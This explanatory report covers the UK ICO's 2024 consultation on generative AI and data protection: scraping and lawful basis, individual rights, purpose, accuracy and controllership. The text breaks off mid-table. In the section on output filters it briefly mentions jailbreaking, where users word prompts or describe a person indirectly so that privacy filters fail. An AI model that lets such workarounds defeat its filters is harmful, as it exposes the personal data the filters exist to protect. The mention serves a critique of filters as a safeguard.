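# The UK Information Commissioner's Office report of December 2024 on generative AI and data protection

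## What the ICO asked in 2024, and who answered

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images, audio or video on request. Developers train the models behind them on very large collections of material, much of it copied automatically from public websites, which include a great deal of information about real people. UK data protection law governs what organisations may do with this information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, spent 2024 consulting on how the law applies to generative AI. On 12 December 2024 it published the result, *Information Commissioner’s Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, presented the document in a blog post the same day, calling it the "outcomes report".

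### The regulator and its commissioner

The ICO dates from 1984. Its original job was to give people access to the data that government held on them, according to the Big Issue's *Britain's data watchdog has a warning for big tech and AI companies*. It now supervises almost every organisation that handles personal information, and PoliticsHome lists its main powers as fines, enforcement notices and orders to delete data.

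In 2024 the ICO was still legally one person, the Information Commissioner. John Edwards, previously [New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner](), had held the post since January 2022.

In *John Edwards speaks at IAPP UK Intensive 2026*, Edwards (2026) said that a board would soon replace the single commissioner. Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026) reported his departure that June. The positions in the outcomes report are those of the ICO as an institution, while Edwards gave his own views in speeches, interviews and letters.

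Edwards spoke about AI often in 2024. In a speech on 28 February, *John Edwards speaks at IAPP’s Data Protection Intensive UK*, Edwards (2024) called it "the biggest question on my desk". On 15 May, in *No regulatory wild west*, Edwards (2024) rejected the complaint that nobody regulates AI. He said data protection law is "technology neutral", so it covers any system that uses personal information. He added that the consultations were one way for the ICO to avoid acting too late on AI, as regulators had on social media. His interview with the Big Issue came out on 19 November, the day the ICO opened an online anniversary exhibition, *Our lives, our privacy* (ICO, 2024). In the interview, he warned that AI companies were in a race for territory in which "corners can be cut".

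Five weeks after the outcomes report, Edwards wrote to the prime minister and two other ministers about economic growth. In the letter, which he signed for the ICO (2025), he described regulatory uncertainty as a possible barrier to investment in AI and promised "a single set of rules" for those who develop or use it.

### The law in outline

The two relevant statutes are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Both concern personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Some respondents to the consultation misunderstood this definition. The ICO (2024) found that many organisations were checking only for "personally identifiable information", which is a narrower category. Many developers also said that they had collected personal data only incidentally. The ICO replied that the law applies whether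 or not they meant to collect it.

An organisation needs a legal ground, or lawful basis, for anything it does with personal data. In 2024 there were six:

- consent, which the person gives for a specific purpose;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation on the organisation;
- vital interests, which means protecting someone's life;
- a public task with a clear basis in law;
- legitimate interests, the organisation's own or a third party's.

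Most of the six lawful bases require the use of the data to be "necessary". According to the ICO's *A guide to lawful basis*, this means more than useful or standard practice, and the basis does not apply if the organisation could reasonably achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis and has a three-part test. The organisation must identify a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Edwards told his February audience that this basis might be valid for training on scraped data, but only if the developer could pass all three parts.

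Parliament has since added a seventh basis with a confusingly similar name, "recognised legitimate interest", which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Mayer Brown, *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest*, 2026). It covers a short list of approved purposes, such as responding to emergencies and preventing crime, but not training a commercial model. Using special category data, which includes sensitive information about health, ethnicity or beliefs, requires a legal condition in addition to the lawful basis.

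The ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors* defines a controller as the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor as one that acts only on a controller's instructions. Parties that make those decisions together are joint controllers. Controllers carry most of the legal duties, which gives companies a reason to call themselves processors, but a company that decides the purposes is a controller regardless of the label in its contracts.

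People have rights against those who hold their data. The ICO's *A guide to individual rights* lists eight, of which five matter most for generative AI:

- to be informed that an organisation is collecting and using the data;
- to get a copy of it;
- to have mistakes corrected;
- to have it erased;
- to object to its use.

Several of these rights have limits and exceptions. They also depend heavily on the right to be informed, since someone who doesn't know that a developer holds their data is unlikely to ask for its deletion.

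### An interpretation of existing law

In the outcomes report, the ICO explained how it interprets statutes already in force, without making new law. It told respondents who wanted lighter treatment for AI that there is "no 'AI exemption'". It also described the limits of its remit. For example, using data in breach of copyright law is also unlawful under data protection law, but the ICO cannot rule on whether copyright has been breached.

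Courts can disagree with the ICO's interpretation of the law, and they can take a long time to rule. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, a US company that had scraped billions of images from websites and social media, £7.5 million. Clearview appealed, the ICO appealed in turn, and in February 2026 Edwards was still waiting for a hearing in the Court of Appeal. The ICO's interpretation still matters to developers because the ICO also chooses whom to investigate. Almond made this connection when he wrote that the ICO would now turn to organisations "that are not doing enough".

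The consultation papers had even less legal weight. In the first, the ICO called its position "emerging thinking" and warned readers not to take it as a sign that any practice was compliant.

### Five calls for evidence

The ICO (2024) opened the series on 15 January 2024 and closed it on 18 September. It invited developers and users of generative AI, lawyers, consultants, civil society groups and public bodies to respond. Each of the five papers, or calls for evidence, gave the ICO's initial position on one subject and asked for comments by online survey or email:

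- **January, web scraping.** Which lawful basis, if any, can a developer rely on when it trains a model on personal data from public websites?
- **February, purpose limitation.** The law requires a specific purpose for collecting data and restricts later reuse. How does that work for a model with many possible uses?
- **April, accuracy.** How accurate do training data and a model's outputs have to be?
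- **May, individual rights.** How can people exercise their rights over data in a training set, or in the model itself?
- **August, controllership.** When one company builds a model (the developer) and another puts it into a product (the deployer), which of them answers for the data?

Most of the arguments came from three groups. Developers and technology trade bodies wanted room to use scraped data and to leave much of the responsibility for a finished product with deployers. The creative industries objected to their members' work and likenesses going into models without permission or payment, and pressed for licensing. Civil society groups were most concerned about people who had unknowingly lost control of their data. The ICO also met each group at a roundtable, hosted respectively by techUK, the British Screen Forum and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and held a workshop with the CNIL, its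 French counterpart. Law firms, banks, insurers and researchers also responded, and did not always side with any of the three groups.

| Call for evidence (2024) | Responses from organisations | Responses from the public | Survey answers | Agreed with the ICO's initial analysis | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping (January) | 77 | 16 | 31 | 19 (61%) | Revised |
| Purpose limitation (February) | 46 | 1 | 16 | 12 (75%) | Kept |
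| Accuracy (April) | 25 | 1 | 9 | 4 (44%) | Kept |
| Individual rights (May) | 28 | 3 | 6 | 3 (50%) | Revised |
| Controllership (August) | 16 | 1 | 7 | 5 (71%) | Kept |
| Total | 192 | 22 | 69 | | |

"Revised" slightly overstates the change. The ICO listed its positions on web scraping and individual rights as "updated", but it wrote at the start of both chapters that its view "largely remains the same" and that the consultation had let it refine the details. It described its position on accuracy in almost identical terms but listed it as retained.

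### How much the numbers can bear

In describing its methods, the ICO wrote that it had heard from 192 organisations. That figure is the sum of the five chapter counts, so a trade body that answered every call probably appears in it five times. The number of separate organisations could be between 77, the count for the first call alone, and 192. The same goes for the 22 members of the public, some of whom may have been counted more than once.

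The agreement rates are even weaker evidence. They cover only survey responses, and the ICO counted 69 of those against 125 responses by email. The creative industries were the largest group in each of the first four calls, but the ICO did not say how many of them responded by email. The samples are also tiny. The 50% for individual rights is three of six respondents, and in the accuracy survey four of the nine respondents agreed and four were unsure, so at most one disagreed.

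Respondents' level of agreement does not seem to have determined which positions the ICO changed. The ICO kept its position on accuracy, which had the lowest rate of agreement, and revised its position on web scraping, which a clear majority of survey respondents had supported. It revised the scraping position because respondents gave evidence that developers might obtain data in other ways. That is a sensible way to run a consultation, but it means the percentages are weak evidence of how sound the positions were.

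In one place, Almond claimed more than the responses support. He wrote that they show that a lack of transparency about training data is damaging the public's trust in AI. Organisations may well have told the ICO so, but the consultation drew only 22 responses from the public, 16 of them on a single topic, so it cannot measure public trust.

### What respondents expected it to cost

The ICO also asked what its proposals would mean for organisations in practice, and reported the answers in an annex. About 100 respondents answered at least some of these questions, including 16 developers of generative AI and 32 organisations still considering whether to use it. On the main question, 35 expected both costs and benefits, 15 expected benefits, nine expected costs, 13 expected neither and 16 were unsure. The ICO called the 35 a majority, but at 39% they were only the largest group.

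Regulatory certainty was the most common benefit, with 39 mentions, followed by public confidence in generative AI, with 30. As drawbacks, 20 respondents cited the time it would take to understand and apply the ICO's approach, and ten cited the cost of changing their business model. Very few respondents gave figures. The ICO's table of these results gives a total of 15 for reputational benefits, but the entries in that row add up to 27, which looks like an error. In the fifth call, the ICO asked how large the effect would be instead of whether it would be good or bad. It received eight answers, and only one respondent predicted a major impact.

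The ICO concluded that the evidence was thin and made no major change to its positions because of it. It also suggested that the low response might indicate limited concern about the impact. But the cost of a regulator's interpretation is hard to estimate, and companies that could not estimate it may have left the questions blank. Based on the more detailed comments, the ICO judged that developers would probably face a net cost if they had to use less scraped data.

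## Whether scraping the web for training data can be lawful

Most developers of generative AI train on publicly accessible material, according to the ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence*, its January 2024 paper on web scraping. Some scrape the material themselves, and others get it from organisations that have scraped it. If no lawful basis covers scraped personal data, most of these developers are breaking UK law. The ICO said in January, and again in December, that scraping can be lawful, but only if the developer relies on legitimate interests as its lawful basis and passes all three parts of the legitimate interests test.

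In a hypothetical case, a developer copies several million posts from a public parenting forum to train a general-purpose chatbot. Parents wrote the posts over 15 years, mostly under pseudonyms. They also wrote about their children, former partners and teachers, who never posted anything themselves.

### Why five of the six bases fail

*The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, a chapter of the ICO's outcomes report, sets out the reasoning. Three of the lawful bases do not fit, because no law obliges a developer to scrape, training a model does not protect anyone's life, and the people whose posts are scraped have no contract with the developer.

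Respondents did argue for the other two lawful bases. Some suggested that public bodies could rely on the public task basis. The ICO replied that this basis needs an activity set out in law or an official role, which commercial developers lack and public-sector developers would be very unlikely to have.

Respondents from the creative industries often proposed consent as a lawful basis for scraping. The ICO objected that developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they scrape, and that those people could not have foreseen this use when they first shared the data. People would also struggle to withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. The ICO added that unequal bargaining power can mean professional creators do not give consent freely. It also noted that consent in data protection law differs from permission in copyright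 law.

Consent fails as a lawful basis partly because developers cannot easily undo training when someone withdraws consent. This is slightly awkward, because a technical weakness of the models helps to move developers onto a more flexible basis. The same weakness later makes it harder for them to show that people can exercise their rights.

EU regulators take a similar view of consent. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm summary, describes consent as "effectively off the table". The EDPB was taking comments on the draft until 30 October. The guidelines do not bind the ICO, but they interpret legislation very similar to the UK's.

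### Purpose: what the developer wants the data for

Developers and some law firms cited commercial interests, benefits to society or both. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that any innovation is good for society. Civil society groups and the creative industries disputed this, saying that generative AI can harm people who don't know their data is being processed and can't exercise their rights.

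The ICO had accepted in January that building a model for commercial gain can be a legitimate interest. In December, it said that developers may rely on even a generic or trivial interest, but that a weak interest is less likely to outweigh people's rights later in the test. It still expected a specific, clear interest, even for a model with many possible uses. A developer that claims a benefit to society must give evidence of it, and being innovative is not enough.

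Kirk, Simon and colleagues at Skadden went a little further in *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation*, concluding that a purpose such as "training AI models" would probably fail. They read the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 the same way. The EDPB issued it the week after the outcomes report, at the Irish regulator's request. RPC's *Developing responsible GenAI* describes that request as an attempt to harmonise the rules across Europe. The 2026 draft seems more lenient on this point. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, developing a general-purpose model with no fixed end use can qualify.

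The forum developer could probably pass the purpose test by saying that it wants to build and sell a chatbot. If it said instead that the chatbot would help parents, it would need to show that parents were using it and benefiting. The test alone is unlikely to stop many developers, but a vague answer causes problems in the next two tests, because nobody can judge whether data is necessary for an undefined purpose.

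### Necessity: whether other data would do

The ICO changed its mind on this question. In January, it understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. It saw "little evidence" that developers could manage with smaller, proprietary databases, and it asked for views.

Developers agreed with the ICO that scraping is necessary. They said that training needs enormous quantities of text and images, and that variety improves models' performance and reduces bias and inaccuracy. The creative industries replied that developers could license datasets directly from publishers, so scraping was only a convenience and failed the necessity test. Some respondents also mentioned synthetic (artificially generated) data, but the ICO was unsure how much of a training set it could supply.

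By December the ICO had concluded that the necessity of scraping was "not a settled issue". It had received evidence of other ways to obtain training data, such as publishers collecting personal data directly from people and licensing it transparently. It encouraged developers to look for other sources where possible, and said that those who still wanted to scrape should explain why they could not use one. The ICO did not find that scraping is unnecessary. It also did not name any of these publishers or estimate how much data they could provide, so its evidence does not establish whether developers could do without scraping.

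Kirk and colleagues noted that a developer might argue that a model trained on licensed data would be less accurate than one trained on scraped data, but can't always know how much less before training both. Small trial runs could provide some evidence, though perhaps not enough to predict how accurate a much larger model would be.

Another objection is that licensing, the alternative the ICO recommended, may not be lawful. The article *ICO Publishes Final Response to Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* attributes this objection to Theodore Christakis, a law professor. Days before the outcomes report, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had issued a decision on the publisher GEDI's supply of editorial content to OpenAI. The Garante questioned whether legitimate interests could justify passing on the personal data in that content, and warned that the arrangement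 might breach several provisions of the EU's GDPR.

The objection is strong against licensing news archives. A licence gives the developer the publisher's permission, but the people named in the articles are not party to it and may know nothing about it. The objection is weaker against the ICO's own example, in which the publisher collects the data directly from people and is open about licensing it. But such data is probably much scarcer than news archives, let alone web data.

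The developer that scraped the forum would have to explain why it didn't ask the forum's operator for a licence. The operator can at least contact its users and offer them a choice, but it usually can't do the same for the former partners and teachers those users wrote about. It would also need its own lawful basis for handing over the posts.

The EDPB's draft puts more emphasis on scraping less. Most of the measures in its executive summary limit what is collected: precise collection criteria, filters for certain categories of data, and the exclusion of websites that clearly oppose scraping. Synthetic data is the only substitute for scraped data on the list. A developer that had carefully narrowed its scrape would have a good answer to these points, but the ICO would still want to know why it needed to scrape.

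### Balancing: whether people's interests outweigh the developer's

Civil society groups and the creative industries argued that people's rights should prevail in most cases, because people lose control of their data and cannot understand what the processing will mean for them. Developers replied that generative AI's benefits to society should carry significant weight.

The ICO considers scraping for training to be high-risk because it uses innovative technology and is invisible processing, meaning that the people concerned do not know about it. Developers must therefore complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks. In January 2024 the ICO divided the possible harms into upstream harms, where people lose control of their data when it is collected, and downstream harms, where somebody may use the finished model to produce false information about them or to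 write phishing emails tailored to them.

The ICO dismissed the argument about incidental collection. It also warned that people do not reasonably expect a practice just because it is common in the industry, particularly when developers use information years after someone provided it for another purpose. A parent who asked for advice about a sleepless toddler in 2011 had no reason to expect that the question would help train a chatbot.

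Other respondents relied on court decisions about search engines, which also crawl the web. The ICO accepted that the collection is similar but doubted that the same reasoning applies to generative AI. A search engine indexes existing information and makes it available, whereas a generative model synthesises it into something new. People can also ask a search engine to delist a result, but AI developers' current practices make an equivalent request difficult.

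The ICO also counts financial harm, such as when a fashion model loses income because a generative AI model has used their personal data to create an avatar that replaces them in a show. Kirk and colleagues noted that most companies' assessments had not defined harm so broadly. A developer in this position would struggle to pass the whole test. Selling avatars is a legitimate commercial purpose, but the developer would have to explain why it could not license images from people who had agreed to this use, and the fashion model would lose work to an avatar made from their own data.

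The example helps only creators whose work contains personal data. The ICO said this depends on whether someone can identify a person from the content, perhaps with the help of metadata or a facial recognition search engine. Photographs of a fashion model will usually contain personal data, but an unsigned drawing of a landscape may not, even if the artist stands to lose a lot from scraping.

Safeguards could tip the balance back towards the developer. Respondents suggested many, but the ICO found that most were theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage, and it lacked verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked. This was still unresolved in October 2026, when the ICO was asking developers to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk", as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*.

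### Article 14 and the duty to tell people

All respondents who discussed safeguards recognised that transparency is central. It is also a legal duty under Article 14 of the UK GDPR, which requires organisations to tell people when they have obtained their data from another source. The ICO said it knew of many organisations that were not meeting even the basic requirements when they used scraped data.

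Developers relied on an exemption in article 14(5)(b) for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. They have a point, because the forum developer has no contact details for the parents, and finding them would mean collecting more personal data about people who had chosen pseudonyms. Developers and industry bodies argued that a public notice was enough, and some thought it need only mention broad categories such as "publicly-accessible information". Civil society groups and the creative industries replied that invisible processing goes against people's reasonable expectations even where the exemption applies.

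The ICO recorded this disagreement in its chapter on individual rights but did not rule on when the exemption applies. Whether or not it applies, the ICO expected developers to provide information that was "meaningful rather than a token gesture" and specific enough for people and publishers to understand what personal data a developer had collected. A notice that mentions only publicly accessible information would probably not meet that standard. A developer excused from writing to millions of people could therefore still fail the balancing test because its public notice was too vague.

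The EDPB's draft is more definite. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* explains that under the draft, developers must assess the exemption separately for each dataset, considering the age of the data and the number of people affected. Those who rely on it must publish detailed privacy information, including details of the crawler for public sources and as full a list of sources as possible. Reed Smith adds that they must let people opt out before collection. The forum developer would have to name the forum, though few parents would see a notice on an AI company's website. A message on the forum would reach far more of them but would need the operator's cooperation.

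### Licences and terms of use

Developers also have to consider what other companies do with their models. Some respondents, mainly from industry, proposed licences and terms of use as a safeguard for "open-access" models, which other organisations can run themselves. The ICO accepted the idea, provided that the documents contain data protection requirements and the developer makes sure that users comply with them.

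The second condition is much harder to meet. In January the ICO had described three ways of releasing a model. A developer that runs the model on its own platform can control its use completely. One that gives customers access through a programming interface can filter outputs, limit queries and monitor what customers do. One that hands over a copy of the model may be unable to restrict or even observe its use. Contracts therefore matter most in this third case, where developers are least able to enforce them. UK regulators have not treated this as a reason to oppose open release. In *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, to which the ICO belongs, did not favour any release method but told developers to consider what losing control of a model would mean.

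### Where copyright comes in

Many creative industry respondents argued that scraping copies their work without permission, contrary to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and so cannot be lawful under data protection law either. The ICO agreed that scraping in breach of copyright law would also be unlawful under data protection law, but it would not judge whether scraping breaches copyright. It also noted that some respondents had hoped to use data protection law to address problems that are the responsibility of other regulators.

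A developer could pass all three tests and still breach data protection law if a court found that it had infringed copyright. The ICO said in January that a breach of contract law would have the same effect, so the forum developer should also check whether the site's terms forbid scraping. Creators won the argument in principle, but it will not help them until they establish infringement elsewhere.

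### Special category data

A developer that passes the three-part test still needs a condition under article 9 to process special category data. Civil society respondents could not see how training on scraped data would ever meet one. The January paper had not focused on the subject, and in December the ICO said only that it was scrutinising developers' use of such data under its existing positions. Developers need a condition even when they collect the data incidentally. The exception is information that reveals a sensitive fact only by inference, where the developer does not intend to make that inference. It does not cover a parent's post about a named child's hospital visits, which is health data without any inference.

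The EDPB has tried to find a way through. Slaughter and May report its view that collecting some special category data is practically unavoidable when scraping at scale. It drew on *GC and Others*, a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, sets out the four conditions under which incidental collection might escape the strict prohibition:

- the processing resembles what a search engine does;
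- the developer did not intend to collect the data;
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the scrape would capture any;
- the developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

The first condition depends on the comparison that the ICO doubted in 2024, so a developer may have an argument in the EU that the ICO has given it little reason to try in the UK. The argument would not help the forum developer much in either place, because anyone who scrapes a parenting forum can predict that it will include parents' posts about their children's health.

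Jameson calls special category data "a known problem without a solution". Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues more broadly that the EDPB, in its draft, concedes that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements to match. Similarly, the ICO has ruled out unintentional collection as an excuse but has not identified an article 9 condition that scraping at scale could meet.

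### How much the ICO's position hardened

The ICO maintained that its view of scraping "largely remains the same". Lawyers and specialist publications described the result in different ways. Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI* highlighted the ICO's confirmation that legitimate interests is an available basis, though with hurdles. Kirk and colleagues saw no drastic change of direction but a high bar. Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response* said the position had become "more robust" and could be a "blocker", since a developer that fails on legitimate interests has no other basis.

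The legal test was the same in December as in January, so the ICO's description is fair on that point, but the position became stricter in practice for developers with little documentation. In January a developer could cite the ICO's own understanding that most training required large-scale scraping, whereas after December it had to make that case itself, against named alternatives. On balancing, the ICO moved from listing measures that might help developers to warning that those with poor transparency were "likely to struggle".

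The ICO did not say how much evidence would be enough, or how good a licensed alternative has to be before scraping becomes unnecessary. Slaughter and May correctly read the ICO's reasoning as a "blocker", but it stops a developer only when the ICO or a court finds that the developer has failed one of the tests. The ICO made no such finding about any named company in December 2024.

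## Individual rights, purpose, accuracy and responsibility

A developer that passes the three-part test has a lawful basis for training on scraped data, but the people in the data keep their rights over it. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024), these rights cover the training data, the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), users' prompts, the model's outputs and the model itself. Developers have one month to deal with an objection or a request for correction, or three if they need an extension.

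It is hard to look up or delete a person's data in a generative AI model because the model does not keep its training data in separate records. The ICO explained that models retain "imprints" of the data, which is one reason they sometimes reproduce passages that users did not request.

### Filters or retraining

Developers told the ICO that retraining a model to remove one person's influence was impractical or technically impossible. They proposed to handle deletion and correction in the application built around the model, mainly with output filters, which detect and change particular outputs. Input filters do the same to prompts. According to *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024), from a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, if a man called John Smith asks a developer to stop using his data in outputs, some organisations block information about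 every John Smith, so the developer doesn't have to work out which one he is.

The block in this example also affects people who never asked for it, and a user might get round it by describing John Smith instead of naming him. Civil society groups pointed to "jailbreaking", where users word a prompt so that the filters fail. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* describes filters as inherently unreliable because they cannot cover every use, and asks for personal data to get at least as much protection as copyrighted material. Cripps' *Question five*, a law firm's answer to the same consultation, also concludes that filters alone do not satisfy the full range of rights; a filter cannot, for instance, give someone a copy of their data.

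Civil society groups went much further, arguing that if a developer cannot uphold people's rights, its model is unlawful and the developer must retrain it on compliant data. They accepted that new technology might need new ways of meeting requests to exercise those rights, but they did not accept the use of untested methods.

In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the outcomes report's chapter on rights, the ICO said that filters "may not be sufficient" because they leave the data in the model. Organisations need a way to meet requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. Without effective tools, their processing may be unlawful, depending on the lawful basis. The ICO had asked developers for evidence of practical measures but received nothing clear and verifiable. This weakens the developers' case for filters, because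 they were the respondents best placed to supply that evidence.

The ICO's position is closer to civil society's view than to the developers', but the ICO did not adopt the demand for retraining. Some developers had argued that their models do not "store" personal data at all. The ICO replied that models can contain it, as its guidance had said since 2020, and that generative models may hold training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it. The most demanding part of its position, that individual rights apply to the trained model itself, therefore depended on when and how models retain personal data. The ICO said it needed more research on this and promised to return to the question.

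### Article 11 and people the developer cannot identify

Under Article 11 of the UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), organisations that do not need to know whose data they hold don't have to collect or keep extra information just to identify people. If an organisation can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible. The rights in articles 15 to 20, including access, correction and deletion, then do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

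CIPL argued that developers should be able to rely on this article when they cannot link training data to individuals. Technology trade bodies went further, claiming that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. The article does little to support that claim, since it applies to organisations that are already processing personal data.

The ICO accepted that article 11 might have some relevance but warned developers not to use it to avoid their obligations. Developers must establish, case by case, that they cannot identify the person, and must give people easy ways to supply more information. Slaughter and May concluded that the article was not the "panacea" some respondents had claimed. Article 11 also omits the right to object, which is in article 21, so a developer that successfully relied on article 11 to refuse deletion would still have to deal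 with an objection.

### One erasure request

Suppose a mother who wrote about her divorce on the parenting forum asks the chatbot's developer to erase her posts. Because she used a pseudonym, the developer may truthfully reply that it doesn't know which posts are hers. It then has to let her provide information to identify them, and her username or copies of the posts would probably be enough. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, part of its core guidance on AI, gives a similar example in which a customer supplies a list of recent purchases and the retailer can use it to find the matching entry in its training data.

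Once the developer has found the posts, deleting them from the training set should be simple. The core guidance says losing one person's data is unlikely to stop anyone from training a system, so the developer is unlikely to have a good reason to refuse. But the developer does not have to delete a model trained on the posts unless the model contains the data or someone could use the model to infer it.

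The mother's request becomes much harder to meet at this point. Some models, such as support vector machines, keep some training examples by design. Developers can find those examples but may have to retrain or delete the model to remove them. A chatbot, by contrast, memorises a forum post by accident. The ICO says the developer may then be unable to tell whether the request has any basis, unless the person presents evidence that the model reveals their data. The mother would have to get the chatbot to repeat her posts, which few people would know how to attempt. The ICO also tells developers to test regularly for such leaks, so a developer that had never tested would have little justification for refusing her request.

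The developer could add an output filter that stops the chatbot from repeating distinctive phrases from her posts. This would reduce the risk that other users see those phrases, but anything the model had memorised would remain in it.

The developer might also refuse her request altogether. The right to erasure does not apply if the developer relies on legitimate interests and its interest in continuing is still overriding and passes the three-part test. CIPL wanted developers who receive an objection to be able to count a model's benefits to society, including the need for representative training data. Those benefits are a weak reason to keep one forum user's posts in a training set, given the ICO's guidance on losing a single person's data, but a more plausible reason not to retrain a whole model for her. If the cost of retraining always outweighs the individual's interests, however, the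 right to erasure never applies to the model itself, no matter how carefully the developer considers each case.

The mother would be in a stronger position if she wanted a correction and could prove that the data was wrong. The ICO noted that the developer could not then rely on an overriding interest to refuse rectification. The developer would still have the same technical problem.

### Unlearning and data protection by design

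Machine unlearning could make erasure from a model practical. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to remove the influence of particular data. In its December 2024 glossary, the ICO said that current techniques did not scale to large models, and the responses it received mostly discussed unlearning in theory. CIPL had written in June that unlearning used a lot of resources and could make a model perform worse, especially if the deleted data had been important to what it learned. CIPL also asked how complete the removal must be to count as erasure, and the ICO set no threshold. Unlearning was still difficult in July 2026, according to Privacy World's account of the EDPB's draft.

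Developers had stressed how difficult it is to fulfil people's rights once their data is in a training set. The ICO replied that data protection by design is a legal requirement, so developers must build in safeguards before then. It did not prescribe particular measures, but respondents suggested setting precise collection criteria, excluding some sources and using pattern-recognition software to remove private data before training, among others. Careful design can also make it cheaper to retrain and replace a model, but these measures do little for people whose data is already in an existing model.

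CIPL argued that regulators had adapted rights before when technology made them hard to apply. France's CNIL accepted that nobody can delete data from a blockchain, a shared ledger that keeps every entry permanently, but encouraged developers to store hashes (coded fingerprints of data) or similar references on the chain instead of the data itself. Developers have to make that choice before they record anything, so the precedent supports the ICO's emphasis on design at least as much as CIPL's call for flexibility.

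The ICO also said it was prepared to act against those who ignored its expectations. By October 2026 it was reporting that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

### Purpose limitation

The ICO kept its positions on the other three subjects. On purpose limitation, its *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats building a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, and collecting scraped data may be another. The same language model could, for example, answer customer emails, draft contracts or help people come up with ideas. A single purpose covering everything from scraping to the finished product would make it impossible to judge what data each stage needs. Developers who reuse a training set for a new model must also check that the new purpose is compatible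 with the original one, considering what people expected when the processing of their data began.

Technology trade bodies objected that development and deployment are cyclical. For example, a model in continuous learning keeps training while people use it. Developers and some law firms added that they could not state explicit purposes for a model with open-ended uses. One firm, Cripps, argued in its *Foreword and summary* that the traditional approach to purpose limitation "can't work" for generative AI. Some civil society groups also thought it impossible to define a specific purpose at the training stage, but saw this as developers failing to meet the law. The British Copyright Council doubted that developers had even considered purpose limitation if they had not told people about the scraping.

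The ICO noted the support for separating the two purposes but did not respond directly to the point about cycles. That objection is not very strong, because a company that answers users' questions and later trains on their conversations is using the same text for two purposes and can record both, however often the cycle repeats.

In February 2024 the ICO conceded that purposes are harder to define at the start when a model's uses are open-ended, but it expected developers to consider what kinds of deployment a model could lead to and what functions it would have. That would rule out "developing a generative AI model" as a sufficient statement of purpose. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a purpose that was specific enough, and the ICO said only that it would consider them for its next guidance. Banks and other deployers worried that a developer's stated purposes would restrict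 what they could do with a model. A very narrow purpose could have that effect, so a developer that wants to sell to many industries has a commercial reason to be vague.

### Accuracy

Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose an organisation uses it for. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is how often an AI system's outputs are correct. A tool that suggests plots for video games may invent facts about real people, but one that summarises customer complaints must describe both the complaint and the customer correctly.

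Respondents largely agreed that the standard of accuracy depends on the use. The main objection was about training data. Developers, including one large company, said they could not verify the personal data in a training set because there is no "ground truth", or reliable record, to check it against. Keeping only verified data would also leave the model with less variety to learn from.

The ICO accepted that checking has limits but said that inaccurate training data still leads to inaccurate outputs. Accurate data will not stop a model from hallucinating, or generating false information, though it can reduce the margin of error. Developers therefore have to understand how accurate their data is and be open about it. This is reasonable because it does not require checking every statement. The forum developer cannot find out whether a former husband really forgot a child's birthday, but it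 can know that forum posts contain opinions and one-sided accounts, and tell deployers so. The ICO had also asked how developers could reconcile accuracy with their habit of giving more weight to posts that get a lot of engagement, a choice they control even when they cannot verify what the posts say.

Respondents disagreed about who was responsible for outputs. Developers said that deployers and users choose the purpose and so should answer for accuracy, while a financial services respondent thought developers were primarily accountable for quality. The ICO said that developers must communicate a model's limits and try to prevent unsuitable uses, for example through contracts, and that deployers must inform their users and monitor what those users do. One law firm warned that if disclaimers were enough, developers might put less effort into making models accurate. The ICO did not address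 that incentive directly, and it had little evidence on whether alternatives such as text watermarking work.

The creative industries also feared, in response to the video game example, that models would misrepresent real performers. The ICO acknowledged the concern and pointed to other laws that might help, including the Online Safety Act. An invented story can damage someone's reputation even when its author never meant it as fact, so a low accuracy standard for creative tools leaves other laws to deal with some of that harm.

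### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Nobody disputed that developers are controllers while they build a model, but there was disagreement about each company's role when another company deploys it. Under the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, these roles depend partly on how open the model is. A company that takes an open-access model, runs it on its own computers and modifies it will probably be a separate controller. With a closed-access model, the developer has already chosen the training data, design and safeguards, and the deployer often cannot examine or change them. The ICO therefore thought the two companies were more likely to be joint controllers than controller and processor.

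The ICO worked through an example in which a business pays a developer to adapt a closed model:

| Activity | Who is the controller |
|---|---|
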